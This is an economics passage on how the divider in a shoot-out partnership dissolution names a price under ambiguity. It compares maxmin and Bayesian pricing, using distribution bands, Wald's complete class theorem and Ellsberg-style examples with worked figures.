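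The remaining argument also relies on a strong assumption, that the divider must treat every distribution on the range as possible. Oechssler and Roomets (2023), in *Dissolving an ambiguous partnership*, describe the maxmin approach as an extreme form of ambiguity aversion. Partners who have run a company together for years will often know enough to exclude many distributions. But the belief that supports the hedging price is not far-fetched. Partners who have seen the same accounts and customers may well have similar valuations, and it would be odd for a divider to dismiss this possibility without a particular reason.

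A divider might also name the hedging price because she mistakenly thinks her partner can gain only at her expense. Hargreaves Heap and Seven ask whether people who think this way harm themselves when both sides could gain. They find games in which two maxmin players both do better than two players who follow an equilibrium, so a cautious strategy need not turn out badly even when the reason for choosing it is mistaken. They also note that John Harsanyi defended maxmin play in games where equilibrium strategies give players no more than maxmin strategies do. Robert Aumann doubted that players would use their equilibrium strategies in such games.

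Their reasoning has some force in the shoot-out when the divider's valuation is close to the median of her prior. With a uniform prior between 0 and 10 and a valuation of 6, a risk-neutral divider's best price is 2.75, which raises her expected payoff by only 0.025 above the 3 she can guarantee. If she has even a small doubt about the prior or the chooser's behaviour, the certain 3 looks attractive. With a valuation of 8, the gain is 0.225, nine times as large, so she needs a better reason to give it up.

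A divider can reasonably doubt how the chooser will behave even if nobody is malicious. In *Crain v. Northern*, the contract treated silence as a decision to sell, and Crain did not reply. A chooser who cannot raise the money to buy also has to sell, however much she values the company. The divider with a valuation of 4 in the table names 2.99 because she is sure that the chooser will want to buy her out. If the chooser misses the deadline or cannot find the cash, the divider has to buy and ends up with 1.01, instead of the 2 she would have had at the hedging price. The divider with a valuation of 12 doesn't have this worry, because she wants the chooser to sell.

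Her weak point is mild spite. At her price of 5, a chooser with a valuation of 10 is indifferent between buying and selling, so even a slight wish to hurt the divider would make that chooser buy, which would cost the divider 2. A chooser with a valuation of 8 would have to give up 2 to do the same damage. Suppose that no chooser would give up more than k dollars for each dollar of harm to the divider. The lowest price at which all of them still sell is then

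(b/2 + k × x/2) / (1 + k),

which is a weighted average of the price for a self-interested chooser and the hedging price. If the chooser would give up at most 25 cents per dollar of harm, the divider should name 5.2, which guarantees her 6.8 instead of 7. At a dollar per dollar of harm, she should name 5.5. The price approaches 6 only as k grows without limit, when the chooser would make almost any sacrifice to hurt her.

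## When a Bayesian would name the maxmin price

A divider can name half her valuation without being pessimistic. Suppose she values the company at 5 and holds a single prior for the chooser's valuation, uniform between 0 and 10. At a price of 2.5, she gets 2.5 for certain. At a price of 2, the chooser buys with probability 0.6, which gives her 2, and sells with probability 0.4, which gives her 3, so she averages 2.4. At a price of 3, the chooser sells with probability 0.6, which gives her 2, and buys with probability 0.4, which gives her 3, so she again averages 2.4. She does worse at any price other than 2.5 because the worse of her two outcomes is then the more likely one.

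The divider names the maxmin price here because 5 is the median of her prior. She would do the same under any prior whose median equals her valuation, whether she is risk-neutral or risk-averse.

### A proof from the payoff formula

Her expected utility from a price p is

u(x − p)F(2p) + u(p)(1 − F(2p)).

At p = x/2 both utilities are u(x/2), so she gets u(x/2) under any prior. Suppose x is a median of F. The chooser's valuation is x or less with probability at least one half, and x or more with probability at least one half.

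If the divider names a price p that is d below x/2, she gets x/2 − d when the chooser buys and x/2 + d when the chooser sells. The chooser buys if her valuation is above 2p. Since 2p is below x, this worse outcome for the divider has probability at least one half. If the divider names a price d above x/2, she gets x/2 − d when the chooser sells, which happens if the chooser's valuation is at most 2p. Since 2p is now above x, the worse outcome again has probability at least one half.

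Let q be the probability of the worse outcome. In both cases

q × u(x/2 − d) + (1 − q) × u(x/2 + d) ≤ ½u(x/2 − d) + ½u(x/2 + d) ≤ u(x/2).

The first inequality holds because q is at least one half and utility rises with money. The second holds because utility is concave, so the average utility of two payoffs is never more than the utility of their average. Together, the two inequalities show that no price is better than x/2. For a risk-neutral divider the last two expressions are equal, so the first inequality is enough to show this.

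The proof needs neither a density nor the hazard-rate conditions, and it holds however many peaks the expected payoff has. It therefore covers the earlier prior for the chooser who might have an investor. The median of that prior is 0.925, so a divider whose valuation is also 0.925 can do no better than 0.4625.

But half the divider's valuation may not be the only best price. Suppose the chooser has applied for a permit, and the company is worth 10 to her with the permit and nothing without it. The divider values the company at 5 and thinks the two cases equally likely, so every amount between 0 and 10 is a median of her prior. At any price p from 0 to just under 5, the divider gets p or 5 − p with equal probability, for an average of 2.5. She is indifferent among these prices if she is risk-neutral, but if she is strictly risk-averse she names 2.5, the only price that gives her the same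 payoff in both cases. A risk-loving divider would prefer a price near 0 or near 5, so the proof needs concavity.

McAfee's result shows that the converse holds for priors with a density, so a Bayesian whose valuation is not the median of the prior names a price other than half that valuation.

### A saddle point

Suppose a divider with a valuation of 6 considers three prices, and the chooser's valuation is 3, 6 or 9. The divider's payoffs are:

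| Divider's price | Chooser's valuation is 3 | Chooser's valuation is 6 | Chooser's valuation is 9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 2 | 2 |
| 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| 4 | 2 | 2 | 4 |

The entry in the centre is the highest in its column, and no entry in its row is lower. Game theorists call such an entry a saddle point. For a divider choosing among all prices, a saddle point is a price and a prior such that the price is best against the prior and no prior is worse for the price. Half her valuation forms a saddle point with any prior whose median is x. The proof above shows that this price is best against such a prior, and no prior is worse for the price because every prior gives her u(x/2).

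Suppose an opponent, whom theorists call Nature, picks the prior to minimize the divider's expected utility. If the divider must name her price first, she can guarantee herself u(x/2) and no more. She does no better if Nature picks first and she can fit her price to the prior she sees, because Nature can pick a prior with median x, and her best price then gives her only u(x/2).

A minimax theorem states conditions under which it makes no difference who moves first. Statisticians say "minimax" because they usually work with losses, and minimising the largest loss is the same as maximising the lowest payoff. They call the prior that Nature would pick the least favourable prior. *Statistical minimax theorems via nonstandard analysis* (2022) explains that if a minimax theorem holds and a least favourable prior exists, then a minimax procedure is also a best procedure for a Bayesian with that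 prior. Either condition can fail, as may happen when an ordinary seller has to post one fixed price. The divider in a shoot-out has a least favourable prior whenever the chooser might value the company exactly as she does, because the prior that puts probability one on equal valuations has median x.

### Wald's complete class theorem

The saddle point is one case of a more general connection between caution and priors, which the statistician Abraham Wald discovered in the 1940s. Wald regarded statistics as a game between Nature and a statistician. Furtado (2022), in *The Behavioral Implications of Statistical Decision Theory*, gives the example of a policymaker deciding whether a social programme is worth its cost. Nature fixes the programme's true effect. The policymaker chooses the size of a trial and which results would persuade her to adopt the programme. She can judge a plan by its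 average performance over the possible effects, weighted by a prior, or by its performance under the effect for which it does worst.

*Admissibility is Bayes optimality with infinitesimals* (2021) sets out the terms Wald used. One procedure dominates another if it does at least as well in every case and better in some. A procedure is admissible if no other dominates it, and a class of procedures is complete if every procedure outside it is dominated by one inside it. Wald proved, under strong conditions, that the procedures that are best under some prior make up a complete class. Someone whose procedure is not best under any prior could therefore switch to one that is and never do worse, whatever the truth is.

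The reason is geometrical. If there are only two possible states of the world, each action can be drawn as a point, with its payoff in one state on the horizontal axis and its payoff in the other on the vertical axis. A person who chooses between two actions at random can reach, on average, any point on the line between them, so randomising fills in every dent in the set of available points. If no available point lies above and to the right of a given one, some straight line passes through that point with the whole set on one side. The slope of the line gives relative weights for the two states, and those weights are a prior under which the action is best.

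Wald's conditions matter more when there are infinitely many states or actions. They require, roughly, that the set of choices has no missing endpoints and that small changes in a choice change the payoff only slightly. Without such conditions, some admissible procedures may not be best under any prior. Wald dealt with this by widening the class to include procedures that are only limits of Bayesian ones. *On Extended Admissible Procedures and their Nonstandard Bayes Risk* (2016) describes his results on these procedures.

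The shoot-out violates the continuity condition. For a given chooser, the divider's payoff jumps from p to x − p when the price reaches half the chooser's valuation. Because of this jump, some dividers in the earlier table had no best price, only one they could approach. The general theorem therefore does not automatically apply, but it isn't needed for the hedging price, because the proof above identifies suitable priors directly.

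### Choosing as if one had a prior

Kuzmics (2017), in *Abraham Wald's complete class theorem and Knightian uncertainty*, applies Wald's theorem to people who face ambiguity, and calls someone who follows Wald's approach a Waldian. There may be no single prior that produces her ranking of the available actions. But an expected-utility maximiser with some prior could always have chosen the action she chooses, even if she uses Wald's minimax rule.

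Ellsberg's urns seem to contradict this. *Randomization advice and ambiguity aversion* (Kuzmics, Rogers and Zhang, 2023) uses a version in which one urn holds 49 white and 51 red balls, and the other holds 100 green and yellow balls in unknown proportion. A person may bet on white, which wins with probability 0.49, or on green or yellow. Under any single prior, at least one of green and yellow has a probability of 0.5 or more, so no Bayesian bets on white. A person who follows maxmin expected utility and knows nothing about the second urn bets on white, because a bet on either green or yellow might have no chance of winning.

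Howard Raiffa pointed out in 1961 that she can do better by tossing a fair coin and betting on green if it lands heads and on yellow if it lands tails. She then wins with probability one half, whatever the urn contains. The coin toss dominates the bet on white, so a Waldian who has a coin will not choose white.

Kuzmics's conclusion therefore assumes that the decision maker chooses once, before she receives any information, that she can randomise with known odds, and that she sticks to the result. The last assumption is the hardest to meet for someone who dislikes ambiguity. If the coin lands heads, she holds a bet on green at unknown odds and would now rather have white. She could toss again, but the same thing would happen after every toss.

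Kuzmics and colleagues tested how far real people fit this description. They gave some subjects a fourth option, in which a third party would toss the coin after the balls were drawn and place the bet accordingly, so that nobody could go back on the result. Without this option, 45 per cent of subjects bet on white, and with it 37 per cent did, a difference that could easily be chance. Other subjects first watched two short videos, one explaining Raiffa's argument and the other stressing that the odds are unknown once the coin has landed. Among these subjects, 58 per cent bet on white without the option and 23 per cent with it, a difference too large to put down to chance.

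Many people evidently do not notice the hedge until someone explains it. Even after the explanation, nearly a quarter chose a bet that the coin toss dominates, which no standard model of ambiguity aversion allows. Kuzmics's result describes the behaviour only of people who see the hedge and can commit to it.

The divider in a shoot-out gains nothing by randomizing, because naming a price of half her valuation already gives her the same payoff whatever the chooser's valuation. She can also stick to that price without difficulty, since she won't wish she had hedged whether the chooser buys or sells.

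### Limit orders

Other things besides a coin can hedge ambiguity. *Uncertainty Aversion and the Optimal Choice of Portfolio* (Dow and Werlang, 1988) studies a trader who may buy an asset, sell it short (borrow it to sell now and replace later) or stay out of the market. Dow and Werlang found that a trader averse to uncertainty stays out over a range of prices, which grows with her aversion, whereas a trader who maximises expected utility stays out at exactly one price.

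Suppose a share will turn out to be worth either $100 or nothing, and the trader thinks the probability of $100 could be anything from 0.4 to 0.6. Its expected value is between $40 and $60. At a price of $50, buying might lose her $10 on average, and so might selling. If she is risk-neutral and follows maxmin expected utility, she neither buys nor sells at $50 or any other price between $40 and $60.

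This trader sees the price before she acts. Greinecker and Kuzmics (2022), in *Limit Orders and Knightian Uncertainty*, ask what happens if she must instead submit a limit order beforehand, specifying how much to buy or sell at each price. Suppose the price is equally likely to be anywhere between $0 and $100 and carries no information about the share's value. An order that copies her earlier behaviour buys below $40, sells above $60 and does nothing in between. An alternative order buys below $50 and sells above $50.

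The two orders differ only when the price falls between $40 and $60. In that range, the second order buys half the time, at an average price of $45, and sells half the time, at an average price of $55. The unpredictable price randomizes between buying and selling, as a toss of Raiffa's coin would, so the share's value cancels out and she gains $5 on average. The price falls in this range one time in five, so the second order earns $1 more on average than the first, whatever the share is worth.

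A Bayesian who expects the share to be worth $50 would place the same order. Greinecker and Kuzmics prove more generally that if the trader is not a risk lover, or if no single price has a positive probability, then any limit order that is not best under some prior is strictly dominated by another non-random order. The result holds not only for maxmin expected utility but for any model in which people evaluate known odds by expected utility and never choose a dominated order. An outsider who sees only limit orders therefore cannot tell the ambiguity-averse trader from a Bayesian with the same attitude to risk.

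But the order must be binding. If the price turns out to be $45, she would like to cancel, because the share's expected value could be as low as $40. Greinecker and Kuzmics note that such a trader would rather not see the price until the order has gone through. A trader who never wanted to cancel would already behave like a Bayesian.

They also show that when the trader has a set of priors, a Bayesian whose prior is some weighted average of them would name the maxmin price, so the Bayesian's prior need not be more extreme than the trader's own. In the shoot-out, for example, the divider with a valuation of 6 could not decide between F and G. The chooser's valuation is 6 or less with probability 0.6 under F and 0.4 under G, so the probability is 0.5 under an even average of the two. A Bayesian who thinks F and G equally likely therefore has a median of 6 and names 3. The maxmin divider also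 names 3, but without settling on equal weights.

### A schedule of prices

Like Dow and Werlang's trader, the divider learns something before she acts, in her case her own valuation. An observer would learn more from the prices she would name at several valuations than from a single price. The table compares a maxmin divider with a risk-neutral Bayesian whose prior is always uniform between 0 and 10.

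| Divider's valuation | Bayesian price | Maxmin price |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.75 | 1 |
| 5 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| 8 | 3.25 | 4 |

The maxmin and Bayesian prices are equal only when the Bayesian's valuation is the median of her prior. For each extra dollar of valuation, the maxmin price rises by 50 cents and the Bayesian price by 25 cents. Any prior with a positive density across its range has just one median, so a Bayesian whose prior doesn't depend on her own valuation can name the maxmin price at only one valuation.

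But a divider might reasonably treat her own valuation as evidence about the chooser's, because both partners know the same business. If she thinks the chooser's valuation is equally likely to be above or below hers, whatever hers is, the median moves with her valuation and she always names x/2. Thinking that the two valuations are probably close is not enough. Bauch and Riedel consider a triangular prior that peaks at the divider's own valuation. With a range from 0 to 10 and a valuation of 2, this prior puts a probability of only 0.2 on chooser valuations below 2. A risk-neutral Bayesian then names about 1.41, which is closer to the hedging price of 1 than the 1.75 she would name under the uniform prior, but still well above 1.

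A fixed prior can also produce the whole maxmin schedule if it has many medians. The chooser waiting for a permit valued the company at either 0 or 10, with equal probability. Every valuation in between is a median of that prior, so a strictly risk-averse Bayesian who holds it names half her valuation, whatever it is. Few dividers would hold such a belief, and an observer could fairly dismiss it as implausible, but the prices alone would not rule it out.

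The timing of the choice also matters. Suppose a risk-neutral divider must write down her schedule before she learns her own valuation, which is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 10 and is independent of the chooser's. If she plans to name half her valuation, she gets 2.5 on average. Under the Bayesian schedule from the table, prices run from 1.25 to 3.75. She still averages 2.5 if the chooser's valuation is below 2.5, since the chooser then sells at all of these prices, or above 7.5, since the chooser then buys at all of them. She does better if the chooser's valuation is in between, averaging 3.125 when it is 5.

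Whatever the chooser's valuation, the Bayesian schedule never does worse on average than the hedging schedule, and it sometimes does better. This advantage is weaker than in the limit-order example, where the better order earned more in every case. A fully ignorant maxmin divider considers only the lowest average, which is 2.5 for both schedules, so she has no reason to prefer either. Once she knows her own valuation, the comparison no longer applies, and only a price of half that valuation protects her fully.

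### The same price for different reasons

Three dividers who each value the company at 5 might all name a price of 2.5. The first is a risk-neutral Bayesian whose prior for the chooser's valuation is uniform between 0 and 10. The second is a Bayesian who is certain that the chooser also values the company at 5. The third is fully ignorant of the chooser's valuation and follows maxmin expected utility.

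Suppose someone offers to tell each divider the chooser's valuation before she names a price. A divider who knows it can buy at half the chooser's valuation when it is below 5, and sell at just under half of it when it is above 5. Compared with naming 2.5, she gains half the difference between her valuation and the chooser's. That difference averages 2.5 under the uniform prior, so the first Bayesian would pay up to 1.25 for the information, half of what she expects from the shoot-out without it. The Bayesian who is certain would pay nothing, because she thinks she already knows the chooser's valuation. The maxmin divider would also pay nothing, because in her worst case the chooser's valuation is 5 and the information is useless.

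New information can also make their prices differ. If they learn only that the chooser's valuation is at least 2, the Bayesian with the uniform prior now puts the median valuation at 6 and raises her price to 2.75, while the other two keep theirs at 2.5.

Furtado stresses that in statistical decision theory, the decision maker also chooses what information to gather. To describe a divider as a Bayesian, an observer must therefore find a prior that fits both her price and her purchases of information. If she names 2.5 and refuses to pay 1 to learn the chooser's valuation, she can be described as a risk-neutral Bayesian only if she expects the two valuations to differ by no more than 2 on average. If she will not pay even a cent, she must, under the same description, be almost certain that they are equal. A prior still fits the maxmin divider's behaviour, but it becomes less plausible as the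 observer sees more of her choices.

The following side bet distinguishes a fully ignorant maxmin divider from a risk-neutral Bayesian only if the divider cannot commit to a coin toss. She can bet either that the chooser's valuation is at most 5 or that it is above 5, winning $12 if she is right and losing $10 if she is wrong. A risk-neutral Bayesian always accepts one of the bets, because at least one of the two events must have a probability of at least one half. The maxmin divider refuses both, since either might be sure to lose. But if she can toss a coin to pick her side, and has to stand by the result, she expects to gain $1 whatever the chooser's valuation is, so she accepts too.

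An early version of Kuzmics's paper, *Inferring preferences from choices under uncertainty* (2012), shows that if subjects can randomise among their options, no experimental design can test more than whether they evaluate known odds by expected utility. Experimenters may even provide the randomisation by accident, because they often ask a subject many questions and pay her for one picked at random. *Randomize at your own Risk* gives the example of a subject who bets on an event in one question and against it in another. If a coin toss decides which bet counts, she wins with probability one half whether or not the event happens.

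An experimenter who asks for a price at each of several valuations, then randomly draws one valuation for payment, creates a similar problem. Like the divider who writes her schedule in advance, the subject gains nothing by hedging at every valuation. The problem arises only if she treats all her answers as one plan, and the hedging argument also assumes that the draw comes after the uncertainty has been settled. A subject who considers each question separately will still reveal her caution.

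A price that differs from half the divider's valuation is more informative than one that equals it. If a divider with a valuation of 6 names 2.75, she is not both fully ignorant and maximizing maxmin expected utility. If she is a risk-neutral Bayesian with a uniform prior, the formula (x + m)/4 implies that the median of her prior is 5. If she names 3, she may have a prior with a median of 6 or no prior.

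Either inference requires the observer to know the divider's valuation, but she seldom knows it outside the laboratory. In *Crain v. Northern*, the notice priced half the company at $1 million. A maxmin divider who thought the whole company was worth $2 million would have named that price. So would a risk-neutral Bayesian who valued the company at $2.5 million and thought the other partner's valuation was equally likely to be anywhere between $0 and $3 million.

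## Prices between one prior and full ignorance

A divider might think the chooser's valuation is about equally likely to fall anywhere between $0 and $10 million, but admit that this estimate could be off by up to $2 million. She is neither a Bayesian nor fully ignorant. Bauch and Riedel (*Games and Economic Behavior*, 2024) work out the price she should name if she follows maxmin expected utility.

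### Distribution bands

A distribution band contains every distribution whose cumulative probabilities lie between two given curves. Call the upper curve L and the lower curve H. A distribution G belongs to the band if

H(x) ≤ G(x) ≤ L(x) for every valuation x.

The upper curve, L, is the low-valuation edge of the band, because a distribution whose cumulative probabilities rise early puts a lot of probability on small amounts. The lower curve, H, is the high-valuation edge. According to *New Classes of Priors*, the statisticians Basu and DasGupta proposed such bands in 1995. The bands are part of robust Bayesian analysis, in which a statistician checks whether a conclusion still holds when the prior changes.

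Bauch and Riedel mostly use a band built around one reference prior F. They pick a number e and admit every distribution G for which

F(x − e) ≤ G(x) ≤ F(x + e) for every x.

The band consists of exactly the distributions that can result from moving each possible chooser's valuation under F up or down by at most e, while keeping it within the range of possible valuations.

Suppose F is uniform between 0 and 1 and e is 0.2. Lowering every valuation as far as possible gives L, which puts a probability of 0.2 on a valuation of 0 and spreads the rest evenly up to 0.8. Raising every valuation as far as possible gives H, which puts a probability of 0.2 on a valuation of 1. The probability of a valuation of 0.3 or less is 0.3 under the reference prior, but can be anything from 0.1 to 0.5 within the band.

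The band also contains distributions with a very different shape from F. For example, if every chooser with a valuation between 0.3 and 0.7 moves to 0.5, that valuation has a probability of 0.4. The divider is a Bayesian when e is 0, because the band contains only F, and fully ignorant when e is 1, because any valuation can move anywhere.

### Why only the edges matter

The divider's expected payoff at a price p depends on her belief only through G(2p), the probability that the chooser sells. Within the band, this probability can take any value from H(2p) to L(2p).

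A divider with a valuation of 0.4 who announces a price of 0.15 gets 0.25 if the chooser sells and 0.15 if the chooser buys, so she wants the chooser to sell. Her worst-case belief is H, under which choosers tend to have high valuations and the probability of a sale is 0.1, the lowest the band permits. Her expected payoff under H is 0.16. If she announces 0.25 instead, she gets 0.15 if the chooser sells and 0.25 if the chooser buys, so she wants the chooser to buy. Her worst-case belief is then L, under which the chooser sells with probability 0.7, and her expected payoff is 0.18. Both payoffs are below the 0.20 she can get for certain.

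The same reasoning holds for any valuation x and any band. H is the worst case for every price below x/2, L is the worst case for every price above it, and at x/2 the belief makes no difference. Only the band's two edges therefore matter to the divider, so a divider who considers just two priors, one of which stochastically dominates the other, names the same price as one who also admits every distribution between them.

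### Bauch and Riedel's theorem

In the main result, the divider names half her valuation if it lies between the smallest median of the edge L and the largest median of the edge H. If her valuation is lower, she names the price that a Bayesian with the prior L would name, and if it is higher, she names the price that a Bayesian with the prior H would name.

For a risk-neutral divider, the payoff formula from the single-prior case shows why. Under a prior G, a price p gives her

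x/2 + (2p − x) × (½ − G(2p)).

If the divider names a price above half her valuation, 2p − x is positive and the worst case for G(2p) is L(2p). She gains only if L(2p) is below one half, so 2p must be below the median of L. This is impossible if her valuation is at or above that median, because 2p is greater than her valuation. If she names a price below half her valuation, 2p − x is negative and the worst case is H(2p). She then gains only if 2p is above the median of H, which is impossible if her valuation is at or below that median. A divider whose valuation is between the two medians therefore cannot gain in the worst case by naming a price other than half her valuation.

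A divider with a valuation below the median of L can gain by raising her price. She evaluates her payoff under L at every price above half her valuation, just as a Bayesian with that prior would, so the two choose the same price. She uses L, the edge on which choosers have low valuations, because she hopes the chooser will buy her out and fears one who values the company little and sells to her instead.

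The divider who could not decide between a uniform prior from 0 to 10 and another from 2 to 12 fits this pattern. Her valuation of 6 lay between the two medians, so she hedged. With a valuation of 8 she would name 3.75, the Bayesian price under the higher prior, and with 2 she would name 1.75, the Bayesian price under the lower one.

Risk aversion does not change the medians, so the range of valuations at which she hedges stays the same, though her prices outside that range can change. Bauch and Riedel also assume that the expected payoff under each edge has a single peak, which guarantees only one best price. If F satisfies the hazard-rate conditions, the payoffs under both edges of the band around it have this shape, because moving a curve sideways does not change its steepness.

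Even without that assumption, half the valuation is still a best price when the valuation lies between the medians. Any such valuation is the median of some prior in the band, and no price does better than half the valuation under a prior with that median.

### A uniform prior that may be 0.2 out

With a uniform reference prior between 0 and 1, a risk-neutral divider names

- x/4 + 1/8 − e/4 if her valuation x is below ½ − e,
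- x/2 if it is between ½ − e and ½ + e,
- x/4 + 1/8 + e/4 if it is above ½ + e.

When e is 0.2, the medians of the edges are 0.3 and 0.7. The table compares the resulting prices with those of a fully ignorant divider and of a Bayesian who is sure of the uniform prior.

| Divider's valuation | Maxmin price under full ignorance | Price with the band, e = 0.2 | Bayesian price |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.15 |
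| 0.4 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.225 |
| 0.9 | 0.45 | 0.40 | 0.35 |

An ambiguity-averse divider with a valuation of 0.1 still names a price above half her valuation, but below the Bayesian price. The Bayesian price is 0.15, because twice that price is halfway between her valuation and the reference median of 0.5. The ambiguity-averse divider uses the median of L, which is 0.3, so her price is only 0.1. If she named 0.15 and L turned out to be correct, the chooser would be as likely to sell as to buy, and the divider would expect no more than the hedging price gives her for certain.

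At 0.4 the Bayesian announces 0.225, slightly above the hedging price of 0.20. The higher price would earn 0.0025 more on average if the reference prior were right but lose 0.0075 if L were, so the ambiguity-averse divider stays at 0.20.

A divider with a valuation of 0.9 expects to buy, and her doubts lead her to pay more than a Bayesian divider would. Caution therefore lowers the price when the divider has a low valuation and raises it when she has a high one.

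As e grows from 0, a divider with a valuation of 0.1 cuts her price by 0.025 for every 0.1 added to e, until she reaches the hedging price of 0.05 at e = 0.4 and stays there. A divider hedges once e reaches the distance between her valuation and the reference median. One with a valuation of 0.4 hedges once e is 0.1, and one with a valuation of exactly 0.5 hedges even with no doubt, when e is 0.

Oechssler and Roomets describe the price schedule as having two kinks. With the uniform prior, each extra dollar of valuation adds 25 cents to the price outside the hedging range and 50 cents within it. The schedule bends at 0.3 and 0.7 but does not jump. Within the range, a chooser who knows that the divider is hedging can find the divider's valuation by doubling the price.

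### Hedging at every valuation

The hedging range widens by e on each side, so at e = ½ it covers every valuation from 0 to 1, even though full ignorance starts only at e = 1.

A divider with e = ½ still knows a fair amount, for instance that the chance of a valuation of 0.3 or less is at most 0.8. If her own valuation is 0.1, she cannot be certain that the chooser shares it, which was the belief that justified hedging under full ignorance. The only valuation she can consider certain is 0.5, because it is the only point every chooser can reach by moving at most ½. She can still justify hedging, though, because it requires only a prior in the band whose median is 0.1, such as the uniform prior moved down by 0.4.

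The numbers change if partners doubt a prior in other ways. *New Classes of Priors* describes e-contamination as the most widely used class of priors near a reference prior. The divider thinks her reference prior is right with probability 1 − e and allows any distribution for the remaining probability e. With a uniform reference prior and e = 0.2, the chance of a valuation of x or less can be anything from 0.8x to 0.8x + 0.2. The medians at the two extremes are 0.375 and 0.625, so she hedges over a narrower range than before. With a valuation of 0.1, she names about 0.119 instead of 0.10. If she gives her reference prior at most an even chance of being right, she hedges at every valuation.

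Shifting each valuation by up to e is the better model if the divider has a rough idea of the chooser's valuation but might have misjudged it somewhat. Contamination is better if she fears that she has overlooked something altogether, such as a rich investor backing the chooser.

### A Bayesian who names the same prices

A Bayesian with a fixed prior can usually name the maxmin price at only one valuation. A divider who names a price of exactly half her valuation at every valuation from 0.3 to 0.7 therefore appears to face ambiguity.

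A single prior can still produce the same schedule. It is the uniform prior with every valuation below 0.5 moved down by 0.2 and every valuation above 0.5 moved up by 0.2, limited to the range from 0 to 1. No valuations remain between 0.3 and 0.7, so every amount in that gap is a median, and a strictly risk-averse Bayesian whose valuation falls there names half of it. The cumulative probabilities match those of L below 0.3 and those of H above 0.7, so at low and high valuations she also names the same price as an ambiguity-averse divider with the same utility function.

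This polarised prior is in the band, since no valuation has moved by more than 0.2. It is the least favourable prior at every valuation the divider might have, so if she must write down her prices before she learns her own valuation, she can do no better than to write down the same schedule. An overall plan gives her no protection that single prices do not. Bauch and Riedel likewise find that the prices which are best once she knows her valuation are also best as a plan made beforehand.

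This prior is implausible, like the belief about the permit, so ambiguity is still the more likely explanation for a wide hedging range, at least if the divider's prior does not vary with her own valuation.

### Partners who expect similar valuations

So far, the band has not depended on the divider's own valuation. For partners who expect similar valuations, Bauch and Riedel build the shift band around the triangular prior that peaks at the divider's valuation, here on the range from 0 to 1. The theorem applies at each valuation separately, so the divider still hedges when her valuation lies between the medians of the band's two edges.

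The peak of a triangular prior is not in general its median. If the peak is at c and c is below one half, the median is

1 − √((1 − c)/2).

For a divider with a valuation of 0.2, the median of the prior is about 0.368, because the prior has a long tail of higher valuations. This is about 0.168 above her own valuation, so she hedges once e is at least that large. If the prior peaked at 0.5 whatever her valuation, the median would be 0.5 and she would hedge only once e reached 0.3.

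| Divider's valuation | e needed for hedging, peak always at 0.5 | e needed for hedging, peak at her own valuation |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.500 | 0.293 |
| 0.1 | 0.400 | 0.229 |
| 0.2 | 0.300 | 0.168 |
| 0.4 | 0.100 | 0.052 |

The figures for 0.6, 0.8, 0.9 and 1 mirror these. A divider who expects similar valuations therefore hedges at every valuation once e reaches 1 − 1/√2, or about 0.293. For a divider whose prior always peaks in the middle, the threshold is 0.5.

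The 2022 version of Bauch and Riedel's paper puts the threshold for the similar-valuations case much lower, at 1/8. That figure is wrong because the proposition behind it applies the median formula for peaks above one half, √(c/2), to peaks below one half. With e = 1/8, the divider hedges only if her valuation is between about 0.27 and 0.73. The direction of their result is still correct, since the same e would make her hedge over a narrower range, 0.375 to 0.625, if the peak were fixed at 0.5.

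Knowing more about her partner can lead a divider to play safer. Naming a price other than half her valuation benefits her only if she can predict whether she will buy or sell. A divider with a low valuation can predict this fairly well if she treats the chooser as a typical person from the whole range of valuations, because most such people would value the company more than she does. If she learns that the chooser's valuation is probably close to hers, that advantage shrinks, and a smaller doubt is enough to cancel it.

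The effect appears before the divider hedges completely. With a valuation of 0.2 and e = 0.1, a risk-neutral divider whose prior peaks at 0.5 names a price of about 0.153. If her prior peaks at her own valuation, she names about 0.117, which is much closer to the hedging price of 0.10.

Other information can make her bolder, such as learning of an interval that excludes her own valuation. The theorem also covers this case, with a band whose two edges each put all the probability on a different end of the interval.

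### Milder aversion to ambiguity

All these prices assume that the divider looks only at the worst prior in the band. Klibanoff, Marinacci and Mukerji (2002), in *A Smooth Model of Decision Making Under Ambiguity*, object to conclusions that rest on this assumption. They point out that a larger set of priors may mean that a person has less information, dislikes ambiguity more, or both. An economist can avoid the confusion by stipulating that the set describes only information. But then everyone in the model is as averse to ambiguity as possible, and nobody can tell whether a result would hold for people who are only moderately averse to it.

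Under Ellsberg's weighted average, with a weight of one quarter on a uniform reference prior and e = 0.2, the divider names exactly the same prices as a pure maxmin divider with e = 0.15. She hedges between 0.35 and 0.65, and with a valuation of 0.1 she names 0.1125. Bauch and Riedel's result therefore still holds, but on a smaller scale. The example also supports the complaint about mixing information with attitude, because nobody could tell from the price of 0.1125 whether this divider had less doubt or more tolerance for it.

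Klibanoff and colleagues themselves propose a model with two layers of probabilities. The divider has a set of priors and also a weight μ(G) for each prior G, which measures how likely she thinks it is to be the right one. She scores a price by

the sum of μ(G) × φ(expected utility of the price under G)

over all her priors. The function φ rises ever more slowly if she dislikes ambiguity, just as the utility function u does if she dislikes risk. If φ is a straight line, she behaves like a Bayesian whose single prior is the weighted average. As φ becomes more and more curved, her choices approach those of maxmin expected utility.

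Bauch and Riedel object to milder rules on the grounds that the divider would hardly have such weights, and the objection applies to this model too. They add that a distribution band contains so many irregular distributions that no way of weighting them is natural. This is a good reason not to treat the price from any one set of weights as the answer, but it does not show that a divider with her own weights would behave in the same way.

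A small example suggests that she would come close to the maxmin price. Suppose a risk-neutral divider has a valuation of 0.4 and puts a weight of one half on each edge of the uniform band with e = 0.2. Near her valuation, the average of the edges equals the uniform prior, so without ambiguity aversion she names 0.225. If φ(t) = −exp(−αt)/α, a form that Klibanoff and colleagues show represents constant ambiguity aversion, a higher α means stronger aversion. She then names about 0.221 when α is 10, about 0.209 when it is 100, and about 0.201 when it is 1,000, compared with a maxmin price of 0.20.

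She announces the hedging price only if her valuation is the median of her average prior. At that price all priors give her the same payoff. A small step towards the Bayesian price earns her an average gain in proportion to the step, while the harm from the spread between her priors grows with the square of the step, so a small enough step is worth taking. The maxmin divider judges each step by the worst prior, under which even a small step brings a proportional loss, so she keeps to the hedging price over a whole range of valuations. Exact hedging over a range therefore depends on a rule that singles out the worst case, as both maxmin expected utility and Ellsberg's rule do, whereas many kinds of ambiguity aversion would produce prices that only lean towards half the valuation.

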